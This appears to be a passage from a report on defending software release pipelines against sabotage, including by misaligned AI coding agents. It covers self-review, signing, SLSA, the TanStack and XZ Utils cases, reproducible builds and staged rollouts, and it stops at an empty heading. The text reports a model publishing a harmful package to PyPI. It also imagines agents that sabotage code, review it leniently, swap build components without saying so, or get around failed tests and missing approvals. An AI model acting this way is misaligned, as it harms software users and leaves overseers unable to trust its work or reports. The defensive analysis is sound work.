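*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 people in the US and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells a separate code review tool, so it benefits if this practice looks risky. The survey also found that 82% still have developers manually review most or all AI-written code, so many of those organisations probably have a human check as well.

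Using one model for both jobs is convenient because the company already pays for it and has already agreed to let the model's developer see the code. The evidence that models go easy on their own work is weaker than one might expect. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same code preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers removed surface features such as documentation. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found that models rejected good corrections to their own writing no more often than fresh copies did. That experiment used written instructions rather than code.

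Shared blind spots are a better-supported concern. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another developer did no better than Claude on Claude's own work. The study is small, but it suggests that a company shouldn't choose a weak second reviewer just because it is a different model.

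In the larger test by Yang and colleagues, a reviewer from a second developer caught about two thirds of the flaws that a Claude reviewer missed. That is a substantial gain, but well below the 91% of all flaws that GPT-6-Sol caught. Flaws that are hard for one model to catch tend to be hard for others. All three reviewers missed 28 of the 1,088 flaws, compared with fewer than two expected if their misses were independent.

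The reviewers in all of these studies were presumably trying to do the job. A misaligned model might not try, and a copy of it would probably share whatever fault had led it to sabotage the code. For example, if a mention of Tibet makes DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, as CrowdStrike's results suggest, the same mention might make a second copy review that code less carefully, even if the two copies never communicate or have a plan.

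OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and it watches for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare how often people and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get comments that lead to a code change. Code was changed after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on changes by people. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But neither figure counts problems the reviewer didn't mention, and a model protecting its own sabotage would leave it unmentioned.

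The risk is greatest where people no longer know the code well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete picture of how it works. If Claude also reviews a change to that code, a fault in the model could affect both the writing and the review, and the team may not know that part of the program well enough to notice.

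A reviewer from a different developer offers more protection than an older or smaller model from the same one. A company's models are likely to share training data and methods, so a fault in that training can affect several of them. Models from different developers still have a lot in common because they learn from much of the same public text. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

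Cost limits how widely a company can use a second reviewer. Anthropic's Code Review averages $15 to $25 per change, so at Datadog's volume, reviewing every change at that depth would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a week. A company that can't justify paying for two such reviews of every change could use a model from a second AI developer only on code that handles logins, encryption or updates, and on a random sample of everything else.

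## Code signing and records of origin

After a change passes review and testing, the remaining steps mostly protect it from tampering. Much of that protection comes from signatures and records of origin. They can stop an outsider from replacing a company's update with a harmful one, but they give the same protection to a change that was already sabotaged when it passed review.

### What a signature proves

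When the photo program's new version is ready, the release system computes the file's hash, a short value that serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash whatever the size of the file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. The system then uses a private key, which the company keeps secret, to compute a signature from the hash. The company publishes the signature with the file.

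The updater on a user's machine already has the matching public key, usually from the original installation. The updater computes the hash of the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that the signature is valid for that hash. Anyone with the public key can run this check, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

If the check passes, a holder of the private key signed this exact file. AOMEI's updater lacked this protection because it relied on a checksum that no key protected.

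A valid signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, that the version is the newest, or that the company meant to release it. According to SLSA, a bare signature means only what the signer and the checker have agreed it means, so one company might sign every file it builds and another only files that have passed its tests. An attestation removes this ambiguity because it is a signed statement with explicit claims, such as which source code went into a file. Provenance is one kind of attestation.

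### Dividing the authority to sign

The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the authority to sign among several keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four main roles:

- The targets role signs a list of the files that users may install, with each file's hash and size.
- The snapshot role signs a record of which versions of those lists are current, so that an attacker can't combine old and new files into a set that never existed.
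- The timestamp role signs a short-lived notice that points to the latest snapshot. If an attacker blocks new updates, the notice expires and the updater can tell that something is wrong.
- The root role names the keys for all the roles and sets how many of them must sign.

The timestamp key usually has to be on a connected server because it signs at regular intervals, but the company can keep the more powerful keys offline. Someone who stole only the timestamp key could hide new updates for a while but couldn't get a harmful file installed, because the targets role would not have listed it.

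The Update Framework also supports thresholds, such as requiring signatures from any two of three keys. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.7%. But the thefts won't be independent if all three keys are on one server, or if one AI agent can use all of them.

The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. For example, a company could let an agent sign the photo program's translation files but not the program itself. This design would probably have stopped the AOMEI attack if the company had kept the targets keys off its update server.

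### Public logs of releases

Dividing the keys doesn't help much if the people who hold them sign, or are tricked into signing, a special version for one victim. A transparency log makes secret releases easier to detect. It is a public list where a company records every official release, designed so that nobody can alter or remove old entries unnoticed.

Google keeps such a log for its own Android apps released after 1 May 2026. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a signature as a "certificate of origin" and the log as a "certificate of intent". Each entry contains the app's name, version number, hash and hash type. Anyone with a copy of an app can compute its hash and look for it in the log. If a Google-signed app released after that date is missing, Google did not intend to release it.

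Google explains that adding an entry to the log is separate from signing, so an attacker who stole the signing key would also have to get a harmful app into the log to make it look official. Researchers could then see an entry that matched no known release. This would help against attackers like those in the Notepad++ case, who altered updates only for selected users.

The log works only if people check it, and Google encourages outside groups to monitor it. An entry contains the app's hash but not the app, so a researcher who sees a suspicious entry still has to find a copy to study. Checking the log can't detect sabotage in the approved source code, because every user gets the same officially logged file.

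### Provenance and SLSA's build levels

How much a customer or package registry can rely on a provenance record depends on who could have falsified it. SLSA's *Build* track grades this in three levels.

| Build level | What it requires | What falsifying the record would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the file was built, which may be unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
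| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | Exploiting a weakness that is beyond most attackers |

At level 2, the service signs the record, but a project's own build steps may still be able to reach the signing credentials or affect a later build. Level 3 requires the service to prevent both. The presentation *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* explains that the code-hosting company GitLab does this by having its central system create and sign the record after the build has finished. The build never has access to the signing credentials, so harmful code inside it can't use them.

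### TanStack: valid records for harmful packages

TanStack is a family of free components for building websites, which developers get from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the harmful versions stole passwords and keys from machines that installed them, then tried to spread through other packages that the victims maintained.

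The attacker ran code inside TanStack's real release system and used its permission to publish, so the harmful packages had valid provenance. It listed the correct source repository, build service and release instructions, and a customer who compared it with that of a legitimate release would have found nothing wrong.

Several reports said that the packages had valid level 3 provenance. SLSA disputes this in its account of the attack, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Level 2 protects against an impostor who publishes a lookalike package, since the impostor can't produce a record that points to TanStack's repository. It didn't protect against the TanStack attacker, who was already inside the system that produces the real records.

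Level 3 requires that no build can tamper with stored files another build uses, influence a later build's environment, or reach the build service's secrets. SLSA says the attack broke all three rules and that a service enforcing them would have prevented it. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the claim is credible because the rules cover the route the attacker took.

Level 3 would not have corrected the unsafe project settings that first let the attacker in. SLSA doesn't assess such settings, and an attacker could exploit them in other ways, such as stealing passwords. Level 3 shows that the service faithfully turned its inputs into a package, but not that the source code and build instructions were written in good faith or that the outside components are safe.

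Both release runs that published the harmful packages ended in failure, which was a warning sign. The project's tests had failed, so the normal publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared on npm anyway. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded.

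TanStack's timeline suggests that an automatic response could have done even more. The first run ended at 19:20:47, and the second batch of packages reached npm at 19:26:14. A rule that suspended publishing after the first failure would have had almost five and a half minutes to take effect and could have stopped about half of the harmful versions. TanStack had no internal alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. According to the timeline, the researcher reported it publicly at about 19:50, half an hour after the first packages appeared, although news reports such as heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) give the delay as 20 minutes.

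TanStack considers it lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, and says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. An alert on failed runs is easy to set up and worth having, but it would not have caught an attacker whose code didn't break the tests.

### When the author is the problem

The TanStack attacker, an outsider with no right to publish, had to take over the release system. A misaligned AI wouldn't need to do this if a reviewer approved its sabotaged change. Even a level 3 service would not reject the change, and the release run would succeed, so an alert on failed runs would not go off.

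Code signing and records of origin therefore protect against outsiders but not against the code's author. Better protection against the author has to start with how code changes are approved.

In November, SLSA (2025) added a source track to version 1.2 of its standard to cover how people write, review and manage source code. SLSA's *Source* divides the track into four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 also requires the service that hosts the code to preserve its full history and sign a record of who made each change, when, and under which rules. Level 3 requires the service to enforce the project's rules continuously, and level 4 also requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

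SLSA (2025) proposed the two-person rule in April 2025 and called it the strongest control available against many attacks on source code. It acknowledged that the rule was controversial, because a project with a single maintainer has no second person to ask. SLSA put the rule at the top level so that small projects could still reach the first three levels.

At level 4, someone else would have had to approve Jia Tan's changes to XZ Utils. That review might have exposed the parts of the backdoor that were in the source. It would not have covered the part that existed only in the packaged release file, but checking that the file was built from the official source could have caught that part.

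### Who counts as an author or approver

SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human, so two AI models can't satisfy its two-person rule, even if they come from different companies. If an AI agent proposes a change from its own account, two humans have to approve it.

The standard allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", meaning an automated system that no one can influence alone. One of its examples is Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to outside components. A coding agent probably shouldn't qualify, because it acts on the text it reads, and anyone who can file a bug report can supply some of that text. But each organisation decides which robots to trust, so a customer should check what exceptions a project has made.

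The gap is larger when an engineer submits an agent's code from their own account. The engineer counts as one trusted person and the reviewer as the other, so the change meets level 4 even if the engineer never read the code. The record correctly lists the accounts involved, but it doesn't show that an AI wrote the change.

Written labels are not a reliable substitute. In the TanStack attack, the harmful code carried the author name "claude" and a made-up address, but it did not come from Anthropic's Claude account. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes a programming tool that added an AI co-author label to work done with its AI features turned off. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the AI model and version on a separate "Assisted-by" line, and bars AI agents from adding the sign-off that contributors use to vouch for a change. These rules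 make honest disclosure clearer but can't force anyone to disclose.

From level 2, SLSA requires the hosting service to attribute changes to accounts whose identity it has checked, so an attacker can't just type in someone else's name. A company can also give each coding agent its own account and record which version of the model was running. SLSA leaves the detailed format of these records to the hosting services, so a company that wants the model version included has to arrange for that.

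TODO Group (2026) describes one attempt to fill this gap, OpenFab, which turns a written request into a specification and code, checks the code, and signs a record of how it was made. It can also require several people to approve a change before it is merged. The record would help an investigator reconstruct what the AI did. However, OpenFab also generates the criteria that the code has to meet, so a misaligned model could write criteria that its sabotaged code satisfies. The signed record would then accurately report that every check had passed.

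These records let a customer refuse a release whose source code lacked the required approvals. They also help a company find an agent's other changes if one change turns out to be harmful, but they don't stop sabotage by themselves.

### Who may trigger a signed release

A company also has to decide who or what can start the signing and publication of a new version. This can be a person, an automated job or an AI agent.

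An automated job builds every release the same way and prevents anyone from slipping in a file from their own laptop. It also reduces the number of people who need permission to publish. TanStack noted that having seven maintainers with access to its npm packages gave attackers seven people whose credentials they could try to steal. But nobody may be watching when an automated job goes wrong. TanStack's automated permission had "no per-publish review", so once the attacker's code was running in the release job, it could publish anything.

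Eleven days after the attack, GitHub, which runs npm, made a human approval step generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that an automated job can place a finished package in a queue, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) notes that the job needs no second proof to queue a package, so projects can still automate everything up to the approval.

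If TanStack had used this step and allowed its release job only to queue packages, the harmful versions would have waited for approval. A maintainer would very likely have questioned dozens of packages that nobody had planned to release. A sabotaged change in a planned release is much harder to spot at approval, because the maintainer sees the package and version number they expected. The second proof of identity shows that a maintainer was present, but they may not have examined the code. Frequent requests also encourage careless approval, so a project that releases after every merged change might do better to group changes into fewer releases.

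An AI agent could examine each release more thoroughly than a busy maintainer would. It could read every change since the last version, compare the finished package with its source, and check whether the release run succeeded. It could also approve an urgent security fix at night. Signing systems already permit this. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a guide from Sigstore, which provides free signing tools, says that the signers in The Update Framework can be robots or "anything that can sign things".

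If the same model writes, reviews and releases the code, a single fault in the model can let a sabotaged change reach users. A model may also misuse the power to publish, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it put a harmful package on PyPI. An agent under pressure to finish a release might treat a failed test or a missing approval as an obstacle to get around.

For software that many people install, it is probably safest to have an automated job build and queue each release and a person approve it. An AI agent, preferably from a different developer than the model that wrote the code, could inspect the queue and hold back suspicious releases without having the power to approve releases. A misaligned agent could still delay a security fix, but people would notice the delay and could overrule the agent. The company could enforce this arrangement by requiring two signatures on every release, one from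 the build system and one made with a key that only a person can use.

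## Reproducible builds

A provenance record comes from the build system, so an attacker who takes over that system can get a valid record for a harmful file, as happened to TanStack. Rebuilding the program on somebody else's machine and comparing the results gives a check that doesn't rely on the original system. The comparison only works if two untampered builds produce exactly the same file, and most software needs some work before they do. Oreofe Solarin tried to build container images (programs packed together with everything they need to run) from 2,000 public projects. According to a February summary by Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that works on this problem across many Linux distributions, only 56% of them built at all, and 2.7% of those produced identical images without modification.

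### Why two honest builds differ

*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) attributes most of the differences to timestamps. Many build tools write the current time into the finished file, so building the photo program at 10:00 and again at 10:05 gives two different files. Some tools also record the folder where the build ran, which may include the builder's user name. Computers can list a folder's files in different orders, so a tool that packs them in the order listed can produce different archives. A newer compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) may also translate the same source differently.

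Developers sometimes introduce differences between builds on purpose. In April, Reproducible Builds (2026) described Rust programs that embed random bytes during the build. The bytes serve as a secret that helps the programs resist a certain kind of attack, but most users download the same ready-made file, so the secret is public.

Most of the fixes are simple. A project can give every build tool one fixed time, usually the date of the last source change, and can sort file lists and remove folder names. It also has to record the exact version of each tool so that others can install the same ones. Debian keeps these versions in a "buildinfo" file for each package. Together, though, the fixes take a lot of work. Levsen, who has worked on the problem since 2014, counts 4,347 fixed bugs in Debian alone.

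### Checking a release by rebuilding it

Levsen's service, reproduce.debian.net, tries to rebuild the packages that Debian actually distributes. For each one, it reads the buildinfo file, installs the listed versions of the tools in a clean environment, runs the build and compares the result with the published file. The comparison needs only the two files' hashes.

If the hashes differ, somebody has to find out why. The tool diffoscope unpacks both files and shows the differences in readable form. The cause is usually harmless, such as a date in a manual page, but Levsen's list of common causes ends with a warning that backdoors might be among them.

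Suppose an attacker changes the official build machine so that it adds harmful code to the photo program. The source looks clean and the signature is valid. But three rebuilders on their own machines get a file without the added code. Their hashes match one another but not the official hash, so the official build machine is the obvious suspect. With only one rebuilder, nobody could tell at first which machine was at fault, and a compromised rebuilder could confirm a bad file. Levsen asks other people to run rebuilders for this reason. By May, Debian had five or six.

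Users can also require that independent rebuilds match a package before they install it. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) reported on repro-threshold, a tool that intercepts each Debian download and requests signed confirmation from independent rebuilders. The demonstration uses two rebuilders, and an installation fails if the package or anything it depends on lacks confirmation. A company can also compare separate builds of its own releases. The DevGuard project, for example, builds its software on GitHub and on a separate German government platform, then compares the hashes.

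Rebuilding software on separate machines doesn't expose sabotage if every machine uses the same compromised component. Muto and Suzaki, whose paper appears in the same June report, warn that rebuilders may reproduce a compromised build without noticing. In the TanStack attack, the harmful code came from files stored in the project's build service. SLSA points out that a rebuilder with its own infrastructure would not have received those files, so its package would have differed. But if the harmful code had been in an npm component, every rebuilder would have downloaded it.

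### How much software gets rebuilt

In May 2026, Debian turned reproducibility from a goal into a release rule. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian now blocks a new package from its next release, forky, if rebuilders can't reproduce it. It also blocks a new version of an existing package if the package used to be reproducible and no longer is. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited maintainers to request exceptions and said the number should fall over time.

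Nix, the package system behind the NixOS Linux distribution, also has high rates of reproducible packages. Fedora had planned to expect packages to be reproducible too, but postponed the change to Fedora 44, according to Reproducible Builds' *2025-09* draft report. Package registries are further behind, as Reproducible Builds (2026) showed for PyPI in results published in July.

| Software | Identical when rebuilt | Reported by |
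|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for standard PC processors | 97.2% of packages | Levsen, May 2026 |
| Debian's current release, for the same processors | 95.6% of packages | Levsen, May 2026 |
| Security updates to Debian's current release | 82.7% of packages | Levsen, May 2026 |
| Nix packages | Up to 93% in 2024 | Reproducible Builds, June 2026 |
| Android apps from the IzzyOnDroid store | 66.7% of apps | Reproducible Builds, June 2026 |
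| Popular PyPI packages, using Google's rebuilding tool | 19.1% of rebuilds | Reproducible Builds, July 2026 |

The low rate for Debian's security updates is based on a small group of packages, with only 15 failures. It still matters because users install these updates quickly and have little time to wait for an investigation.

PyPI's reproducibility rate is low partly because its packages usually don't record which source code and tools produced them. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026) proposes that build tools record this automatically, so that package authors would have no extra work. PyPI could then show which trusted organisations had reproduced a file.

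For now, Google's *OSS Rebuild* has to work out how each package was probably built. The service covers popular packages on npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the Rust registry, and publishes a signed record when a rebuild succeeds. It doesn't require identical files. According to *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (2025), it first removes unimportant differences, such as how an archive was compressed. Dietrich and colleagues, who produced the PyPI figure in the table, tested their own looser comparison, which accepted 78.9% of the rebuilds made with Google's tool where the source code matched. A looser comparison makes far more packages checkable, but an attacker could try to hide something in a difference it ignores.

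Nobody seems to have measured what share of installed software outsiders rebuild. Debian users are well covered, since only 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible on the example system in Levsen's talk. For most people the share is probably small, because the companies that make Windows, iOS and most phone apps don't publish all of their source code. Of the five compromised products compared earlier, outsiders could have rebuilt only XZ Utils. Google's service covers thousands of packages, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild*, while the three registries hold millions. It must cover a much higher share of downloads, since it starts with popular packages.

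Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid store had once reproduced. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched the originals, so about 78% were still reproducible. Most failures occurred because outside components were no longer available. A company that may need to investigate an old release should therefore keep copies of the tools and components used to build it.

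### The dispute over XZ Utils

Jia Tan hid the machine code for the XZ Utils backdoor in compressed test files in the public repository, but put the script that activated it only in the packaged release archive. Most Linux distributions built XZ Utils from that archive.

*Reproducible Builds* (2024), an essay by the Rust maintainer for the Linux distribution openSUSE, criticises the work of the project of the same name. It argues that rebuilding would not have exposed the backdoor, because everyone would have started from the same archive and produced the same harmful file. This is correct for the usual kind of rebuild. A service like Levsen's starts from the source package that Debian used, so it would have reported a match.

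*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a different check that compares two builds of the program, one from the release archive and one from the public repository. Comparing the archive with the repository directly gives too many false alarms, because legitimate archives often include extras such as ready-made manual pages. Those extras shouldn't affect the compiled program, so the two builds should be identical.

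Malka, a NixOS developer, built a backdoored version from both the archive and the repository, and the two builds matched. The backdoor targeted Debian and Fedora, and its script did nothing on NixOS. After Malka changed a setting to make the script run, the main library was 258 kilobytes when built from the archive and 210 kilobytes when built from the repository. Comparing the builds would therefore have exposed the backdoor on Debian and Fedora, but not on unmodified NixOS.

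So the two sides are mostly talking about different checks. Malka's check could have exposed the backdoor if a targeted distribution had been running it in February 2024 and people had taken the mismatch seriously. Jia Tan had an explanation for the memory errors and might have had one for the mismatch too. An attacker who knew about the check could also have put the whole backdoor in the repository. mdeslaur (2024), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, doubted in *A backdoor in xz* that anyone would have noticed the code there.

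Projects can also close this gap themselves by making release archives that anyone can regenerate from the repository, as the database PostgreSQL does. Nobody then has to inspect the archive separately. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that people's time is better spent auditing the source.

The openSUSE essay also argues more broadly that reproducible builds aren't worth the effort. Of 78 attacks on a public list, it finds only three that rebuilding might have detected, compared with 30 in which attackers added code to the source. It says rebuilding would not have detected the SolarWinds attack either, which seems wrong. The official source was clean, so building it on a separate machine should have produced a different file from the one shipped, and Cannon cites SolarWinds as a reason to rebuild. But SolarWinds would have had to run the check itself, because outsiders didn't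 have the source. The count also matters for AI because it suggests that attackers often tamper with the source code, which rebuilding doesn't detect.

The essay quotes another objection, from the security researcher Tavis Ormandy, that anyone who rebuilds a program to check the published file already has a trustworthy copy and gains nothing from the comparison. The objection is fair for careful users who build everything anyway. Most users never will, but a few rebuilders can check the published files for them and warn everyone about a mismatch.

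### When the compiler is the culprit

Agreement among rebuilders means less if they all use the same compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust."

Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. They also make it recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. They then delete the alterations from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but each new compiler will still contain the alterations. Rebuilders who use the altered compiler will all get the same harmful login program, and their hashes will match.

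David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler that has nothing to do with the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a test compiler. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's, because the unrelated compiler translates source code in its own way, but it should behave as the source describes.
2. Use the test compiler to compile the same source code again.
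3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is unaltered and was made by compiling its own source, the two files should be identical, because compilers with the same behaviour translated the same source. If it contains Thompson's alterations, the new file will lack them and the two won't match. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, even backdoors, as long as it doesn't insert the same alterations. The method requires the suspect compiler's build to be reproducible. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read that source.

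Finding a truly unrelated second compiler is hard. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds mentioned in February, presents one that can be bootstrapped from any standard Unix shell. An attacker would have to tamper with many different shells to be sure of affecting it. If one AI model had written much of both compilers, they might be less independent than they looked.

Another approach avoids trusting any existing compiler. Developers start from a program small enough for a person to inspect, use it to build a slightly larger tool, and continue until they have a modern compiler. Malka describes a 357-byte starting point from the Guix project. For the XZ Utils check, Malka assumes that nobody has carried out Thompson's attack, because it would be extremely complex. That assumption is reasonable for most software, where an attacker could much more easily sabotage the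 source.

### A perfect match for sabotaged source

If a reviewer approves the photo program's two sabotaged lines, every rebuilder will get the same harmful file. Levsen makes the same point about accidental flaws, noting that a reproducible build of insecure software is still insecure. Labelling the program as reproduced by three organisations might even make users too confident in it.

Matching builds narrow the search for sabotage. When independent builders get the same result, any harmful behaviour almost certainly comes from something they all used, whether source code, build instructions, outside components or tools. Investigators can then concentrate on text that people can read instead of taking apart machine code. XZ Utils was an exception, because nobody could have understood its compressed test files by reading them. Projects could reduce this risk by generating such files from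 readable scripts whenever possible.

Rebuilding is more useful against an AI agent that has access to the build system. Suppose an agent maintaining the photo program's build server can't get a release to build, so it swaps in a different component on the server and doesn't mention it. The repository is unchanged, but a rebuild elsewhere produces a file that differs from the released one. The same would happen if a misaligned agent added harmful code on the server. To get a matching build, the agent would have to put its change in the repository, where a reviewer could see it.

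Comparing rebuilds works only if the AI agent can't also control the rebuilder. The agent also shouldn't be able to add packages to the list of permitted exceptions or be responsible for explaining a mismatch. A company that keeps its source private can have two teams run separate build services and refuse to sign a release until the hashes match. An AI agent could do much of the tedious work of removing timestamps and folder names, and anyone with the source could rebuild the files to confirm that they now match, but the agent's changes would need review like any others.

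A mismatch between a program's published binary and an independent rebuild is most informative when the two have always matched before. If they have never matched, the program's maintainers are used to seeing differences, and one more may not worry them. The few percent of Debian packages that still don't build reproducibly therefore matter more than one would expect from their number, because an attacker can choose which package to tamper with.

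## Staged rollouts and waiting periods

Rebuilding a program can show that the released file matches its source, but not how the file behaves on real machines. A company can test that by releasing the new version to a few users first, and its customers can protect themselves by waiting before they install it. Both measures depend on someone noticing a problem before the rollout expands or the wait ends.

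### Releasing in stages

Suppose the photo program has a million users. The company installs the new version on its own staff's computers on Monday, on 10,000 customers' machines on Tuesday, on 100,000 on Thursday, and on the rest a week later. The main official guidance, *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), recommends much the same sequence. It comes from the FBI and the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ACSC.

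At each stage, the company compares the updated machines with machines that still run the old version. Otherwise it might blame the update for crashes that a new version of Windows caused. Most companies watch for crashes, error messages and slow performance. Sabotage is more likely to show up as connections to unfamiliar network addresses, or as other programs that the new version starts for no clear reason. The remote-control tool that AOMEI's backup program installed was one such sign.

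Teams should set the criteria for stopping a rollout before it begins, because people who want to ship a release can usually find an innocent explanation for a few extra crashes. CISA, FBI and ACSC recommend written limits on acceptable error rates and say that teams may need an automatic emergency stop, since automated systems react faster than people. If an AI agent runs the rollout, it shouldn't be able to change those limits.

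### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers an update with an unintentional fault, without staging the rollout. The update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in Falcon, the company's program that watches a computer for signs of attack. The company frequently sends Falcon small files that describe what to look for. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of description with 21 fields, but the code that used those descriptions supplied only 20 values.

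Nobody noticed the missing value for five months because the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked the value up. All 12 automated test cases used the wildcard, and so did the first few files that customers received. The July file was the first with a specific criterion in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, which took it past the end of the list in memory, and it crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

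A separate program had checked the file before release, but it was also written on the assumption that Falcon would receive 21 values. Falcon itself had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list. The company has since added that check, corrected the number of values, and written tests that put something specific in every field.

CrowdStrike also concluded that it should have released such files in stages. Each file now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with time between stages to collect data. Customers have more control over when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code. By 29 July 2024, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

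CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data rather than code, but one of them took down more than eight million computers. A staged rollout should therefore cover anything that changes how a program behaves. CISA, the FBI and ACSC published their guidance three months after the outage, with contributions from CrowdStrike, and it applies to configuration changes as well as code.

### How many early machines are enough?

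Suppose a fault shows itself on a share p of machines during the trial. The chance that one machine shows nothing is 1 − p, and the chance that n machines all show nothing is (1 − p)^n, if they are independent. The chance that at least one machine shows the fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an update goes first to 10,000 machines, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 machines is almost certain to appear on at least one of them (99.995%). A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing, and one that affects 1 in 1,000,000 has only about a 1% chance. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a company needs to update roughly 3/p machines, where p is the fraction of machines the fault affects. That is 3,000 machines for a 1 in 1,000 fault and three million for a 1 in 1,000,000 fault.

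The CrowdStrike fault would have been easy to catch. Even if it had crashed only half the machines that received the file, a trial on ten machines would have had a 99.9% chance of producing at least one crash.

The formula assumes that the early machines resemble the rest. If the new photo program fails only with an old graphics card, and none of the early machines has one, the trial will miss the failure. CISA, the FBI and ACSC advise companies to consider differences in hardware, operating systems, settings and geography as well as the number of devices. A company's own staff often have newer and better-maintained computers than its customers, so staff computers alone make a poor sample.

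A fault can also appear without anyone recognising it. Suppose an update goes to 10,000 machines, of which an average of 10 crash on an ordinary day, and a fault adds another 10 crashes on average. If the company stops the rollout at 17 crashes, it will catch the fault about 78% of the time and wrongly stop about 3% of harmless releases. If the fault adds only one crash on average, the same rule will catch it about 6% of the time, although the formula gives a 63% chance that it causes at least one crash.

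For sabotage, p is often zero. The photo program's missing size check does nothing unusual until an attacker sends a specially prepared picture, and nobody has a reason to send one during the trial. The formula then gives 1 − 1^n, which is zero however many machines take part. A longer trial helps only if the harm eventually becomes visible. According to FireEye's public account, the SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so there would have been nothing to observe in a trial of a few days.

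A staged rollout protects well against accidental faults that crash machines and against crude sabotage, provided that the company monitors more than crashes. It offers almost no protection against a security hole that causes no visible problems.

### Waiting before installing

The company that makes the photo program also receives updates, because it uses components that other people maintain. It can set its tools to ignore any version of a component less than, say, seven days old. Developers call this wait a cooldown. If somebody finds that a new version is harmful and the package registry removes it during that week, the photo program never includes it.

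*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces waiting periods to 2019, when the update tool Renovate added an optional delay. The delay was meant to protect projects from withdrawn packages rather than sabotage. Package authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of publishing it, and projects that had adopted it immediately sometimes stopped working.

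Security became the main reason for waiting periods in 2025 and 2026, after a series of attacks on popular packages. Willison (2026) notes that Python's installer, pip, gained a way to exclude recent packages in January 2026, and that npm followed in February. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, reports that Renovate's recommended settings now include a three-day wait for npm packages.

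Few projects adopted a waiting period when they had to turn it on themselves. Tanaka and colleagues looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's update tool. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot introduced the option, only 135 (9%) had turned it on. Most chose seven days, and none of the 135 dropped it entirely. GitHub has since made a three-day wait the default for routine updates, which should reach many of the projects that never looked at the setting.

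### How quickly people find harmful packages

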